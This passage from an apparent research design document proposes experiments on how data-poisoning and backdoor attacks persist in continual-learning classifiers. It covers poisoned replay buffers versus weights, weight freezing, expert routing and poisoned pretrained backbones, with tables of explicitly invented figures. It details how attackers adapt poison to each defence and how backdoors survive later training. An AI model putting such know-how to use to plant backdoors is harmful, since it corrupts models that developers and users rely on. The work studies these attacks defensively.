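BrainWash makes the new task's gradient oppose the old task's. The hypothesis is that clean replay weakens the effect of this conflict and freezing weights removes it. Testing this with a matched attack requires all learners to have the same weights when the poisoned task arrives. The experimenter could train one network on a clean first task, prune it as PackNet does, and copy it into all four learners. The same poisoned images for the second task would then suit all four equally well. In longer task sequences the learners' weights diverge, so the attacker would have to calculate the noise from a separate reference model.

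At first, only the learner varies. The outcome is the accuracy lost on the first task beyond what random noise causes. If ER loses as much as EWC at similar clean accuracy, the prediction about replay is wrong. PackNet allows a stricter test because, with the first task's mask and output layer, its outputs for old images should be identical before and after training on the poisoned task, apart from rounding. Any larger change means something the old task uses was still trainable.

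Throughout training, the experimenter should also measure the angle between the poisoned gradient and the gradient on old test images. If ER forgets even when these gradients do not conflict, then poisoning causes forgetting in both ER and EWC, but through different mechanisms.

In the second round, the attacker adapts the attack to each method. Against EWC, the attacker includes the penalty when predicting how the victim will train. Against ER, the prediction has to cover several steps of replay. Against PackNet, the attacker would have to target later tasks instead.

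| Matched attack | Adapted attack | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The same poison harms both families |
| Fails | Works | The families share the harm, but the attacker needs a different technique |
| Fails | Fails | The experimenter found no successful attack |
| Works | Fails | The adapted attack was badly tuned, since its attacker could have used the matched one |

The same design works for backdoors. Every learner gets the same triggered images in the first task and then trains on clean tasks, and the experimenter records the ASR after each task. BadNets suits this better than the Latent Task Backdoor because it needs only training data.

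### Experiment 2: poison in the buffer or in the weights

A replay method can preserve a backdoor in its weights, its stored examples or both. Poisoned examples in the buffer may help the backdoor last through later clean tasks. To test this, an experimenter could replace each poisoned example with its original, without the trigger and with the correct label, when the poisoned task ends. Replacing the examples is better than deleting them, which would also shrink the buffer and change its mix of classes.

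In the full design, the experimenter trains one model on a poisoned first task and another on the clean version, then makes two copies of each and gives one copy a buffer with the poison and the other a buffer without it. All four buffers contain the same images apart from the poisoned ones. The four models then train on the same clean tasks with the same random choices, so that new examples overwrite the same slots in each buffer.

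These invented figures show the ASR after the fifth task:

| | Clean buffer | Poisoned buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 4% | 22% |
| Poisoned weights | 35% | 71% |

The 4% in the top left is the baseline, because that model was never exposed to the poison. Poisoned weights alone add 31 percentage points (35 − 4), and a poisoned buffer alone adds 18 (22 − 4). Together they add 67, which is 18 more than the sum of the separate effects.

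The bottom row matters most for a developer whose model is already poisoned. Cleaning the buffer lowers the ASR from 71% to 35%, which is still 31 points above the baseline. Those 31 points come from the weights, so inspecting the buffer would not reveal them.

The extra 18 points show that replay amplifies the backdoor if one adds percentage points, but not if one multiplies odds. An ASR of 4% means odds of about 0.04 to 1. Poisoned weights multiply those odds by about 13, and the poisoned buffer multiplies them by about 7. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined ASR would be 78%, which is higher than the 71% in the table. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and also report the model's loss on triggered images, which has no upper limit.

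If the two figures in the bottom row were about equal, the hypothesis would fail for that attack, because the weights would preserve the backdoor without help from the buffer. Equal figures in the top row would mean that the stored poison could not plant a backdoor in a clean model. The attack on stored labels in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* resembles the condition in the top right cell, since the attacker doesn't alter the incoming data. But the attacker corrupts the buffer again after every round, so the study can't measure how long one corruption lasts.

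Generative replay needs a modified version of the experiment. The cells with clean replay would need both a clean generator and a clean classifier, because a poisoned classifier could still supply false labels for a clean generator's samples.

### Experiment 3: freezing and unfreezing shared parts

Freezing should preserve a backdoor exactly, while further training of the same weights should weaken it. To test this, the experimenter saves a network at the end of a poisoned first task and continues from that point in four ways:

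| Condition | What later tasks can change |
|---|---|
| Full freeze | Nothing that the first task uses |
| Weights frozen, normalisation averages free | Only the scaling of activations |
| Random freeze of the same number of weights | Some of the weights the first task uses |
| No freeze | Everything except the first task's output layer |

The later tasks are clean and identical in all four conditions. A second set of runs starts from a clean first task, because freezing affects ordinary forgetting too.

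Comparing the attack success rate (ASR) with clean accuracy helps explain why the ASR declines. Suppose the ASR falls from 95% to 60% without freezing. If accuracy on the first task stays near 90%, later training has weakened the backdoor in particular. If accuracy also falls to 60%, the network has forgotten much of the task, not just the backdoor.

A drop in the ASR under the full freeze would point to an error in the implementation. An equally high ASR with and without freezing would be a more informative negative result, because it would mean that the backdoor survived for some other reason. Guo and colleagues made a related comparison between backdoors placed in stable and random neurons under A-GEM, but they didn't vary which weights later tasks could change.

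The same test applies to EWC. After the poisoned task, the experimenter trains one copy of the model with the usual penalty and another with the penalty set to zero. The attack is the same in both, so a higher ASR in the first copy would show that the penalty helps preserve the backdoor.

### Experiment 4: true and inferred task identity

This experiment would measure how much of an attack's success comes from sending inputs to the wrong expert. Without any extra training, the experimenter tests the same images twice on one trained network, first using the true task label to choose the expert and then letting the router choose.

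Supplying the true task label also prevents the model from choosing labels from other tasks. The ASR is then always zero for images from outside the target label's task, so the drop in ASR would exaggerate the router's role. The experiment should therefore report results for images from the target label's task separately from results for all other images.

A third test avoids this problem. The experimenter lets the router choose an expert for the clean copy of an image, then gives that expert the triggered copy. The trigger can no longer influence the routing, but the router's ordinary mistakes remain. If the ASR is the same as with normal routing, the trigger does not work by changing which expert is chosen. A random patch of the same size serves as the control, since any unfamiliar object might change the router's choice.

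Lin and colleagues compared confidence routing with distance routing. Both can choose the wrong expert, so neither result shows what the ASR would be if routing were perfect.

The design can also detect forgetting caused by the router. The experimenter tests clean images from old tasks before and after a poisoned task. If accuracy falls only when the router selects the expert, the experts still work but the router sends images to the wrong ones. For EWC and replay methods with a shared classifier, restricting predictions to the true task's classes gives a similar comparison, although it tests competition between classes rather than routing.

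### Experiment 5: clean tasks after a poisoned one

A poisoned task might use up weights that later tasks need, or leave features that interfere with learning them. HAT is better than PackNet for testing the first possibility because it adjusts each task's share of the network automatically. The second task is clean, noisy or poisoned, depending on the run, and every later task is clean. The experimenter records accuracy on each later task immediately after training on it, before forgetting can affect the result.

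Two interventions can distinguish between the explanations. One adds free units after the second task to replace the extra units that the poisoned version used compared with the clean one. The other cuts the connections through which later tasks use the second task's units. The clean run needs both interventions too, since extra units may help any network and cutting useful connections may harm it.

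These invented figures are for accuracy on the third task:

| Intervention | Second task clean | Second task poisoned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Extra units | 81% | 79% | 2 points |
| Connections cut | 77% | 68% | 9 points |

Adding units closes 8 points of the 10-point gap, so lost capacity explains most of the damage. Cutting the connections closes only 1 point, so misleading features explain little of it. If misleading features were the main cause, the gap would shrink mostly in the bottom row.

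A gap no larger than the one after a noisy task would count against both explanations, because any corrupted task would then have the same effect. Training a network on all the tasks together would also show whether the poison causes the same loss without sequential learning. Kluss and Bunzel suggest repeating their exchange attacks on smaller subsets of a task's data, which would show how the damage grows with the amount of poison.

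Contaminated features may do no harm until the trigger appears, so the experimenter should add the trigger to test images from the later tasks and count how many predictions change. The attacker chose no label for these tasks, so the attack success rate (ASR) would miss most errors. For baselines, the experimenter should repeat the count with a patch the network has not seen before and with a network whose second task was clean.

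### Experiment 6: clean and poisoned backbones

Tim and Kuniyilh argue that a backdoor planted during pre-training may persist indefinitely, because later learning builds on the same features. They did not test this, but an experiment could give EWC, ER and an expanding network the same pre-trained backbone, either clean or poisoned, and train them on a long sequence of clean tasks. Each learner would run once with the backbone frozen and once with it trainable. The backdoor should last longer when the backbone is frozen.

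The attacker's training may also improve the backbone's ordinary accuracy, so the clean backbone used as a control should get the same extra training on the same images, without the trigger or false labels.

The pre-training data should also not overlap with the data for later tasks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several attacks on "transfer learning" had used the same dataset for both stages. When they pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and continued on CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks they tested did worse. If the attacker may use data similar to the victim's, the experimenter should treat that as part of the attacker's access and vary it separately.

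The main measure is the attack success rate on each new task, minus the rate with a clean backbone. If this difference falls to zero after a few tasks even when the backbone is frozen, the claim of indefinite persistence fails for that attack. The trigger might still change the features without producing the attacker's label, particularly in tasks the attacker didn't anticipate. Counting every prediction that the trigger changes would reveal this.

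If the backdoor fades only when the backbone is trainable, the experimenter should also measure how much accuracy on old tasks fell. A backbone that loses the backdoor by forgetting the old tasks as well would be a poor defence.
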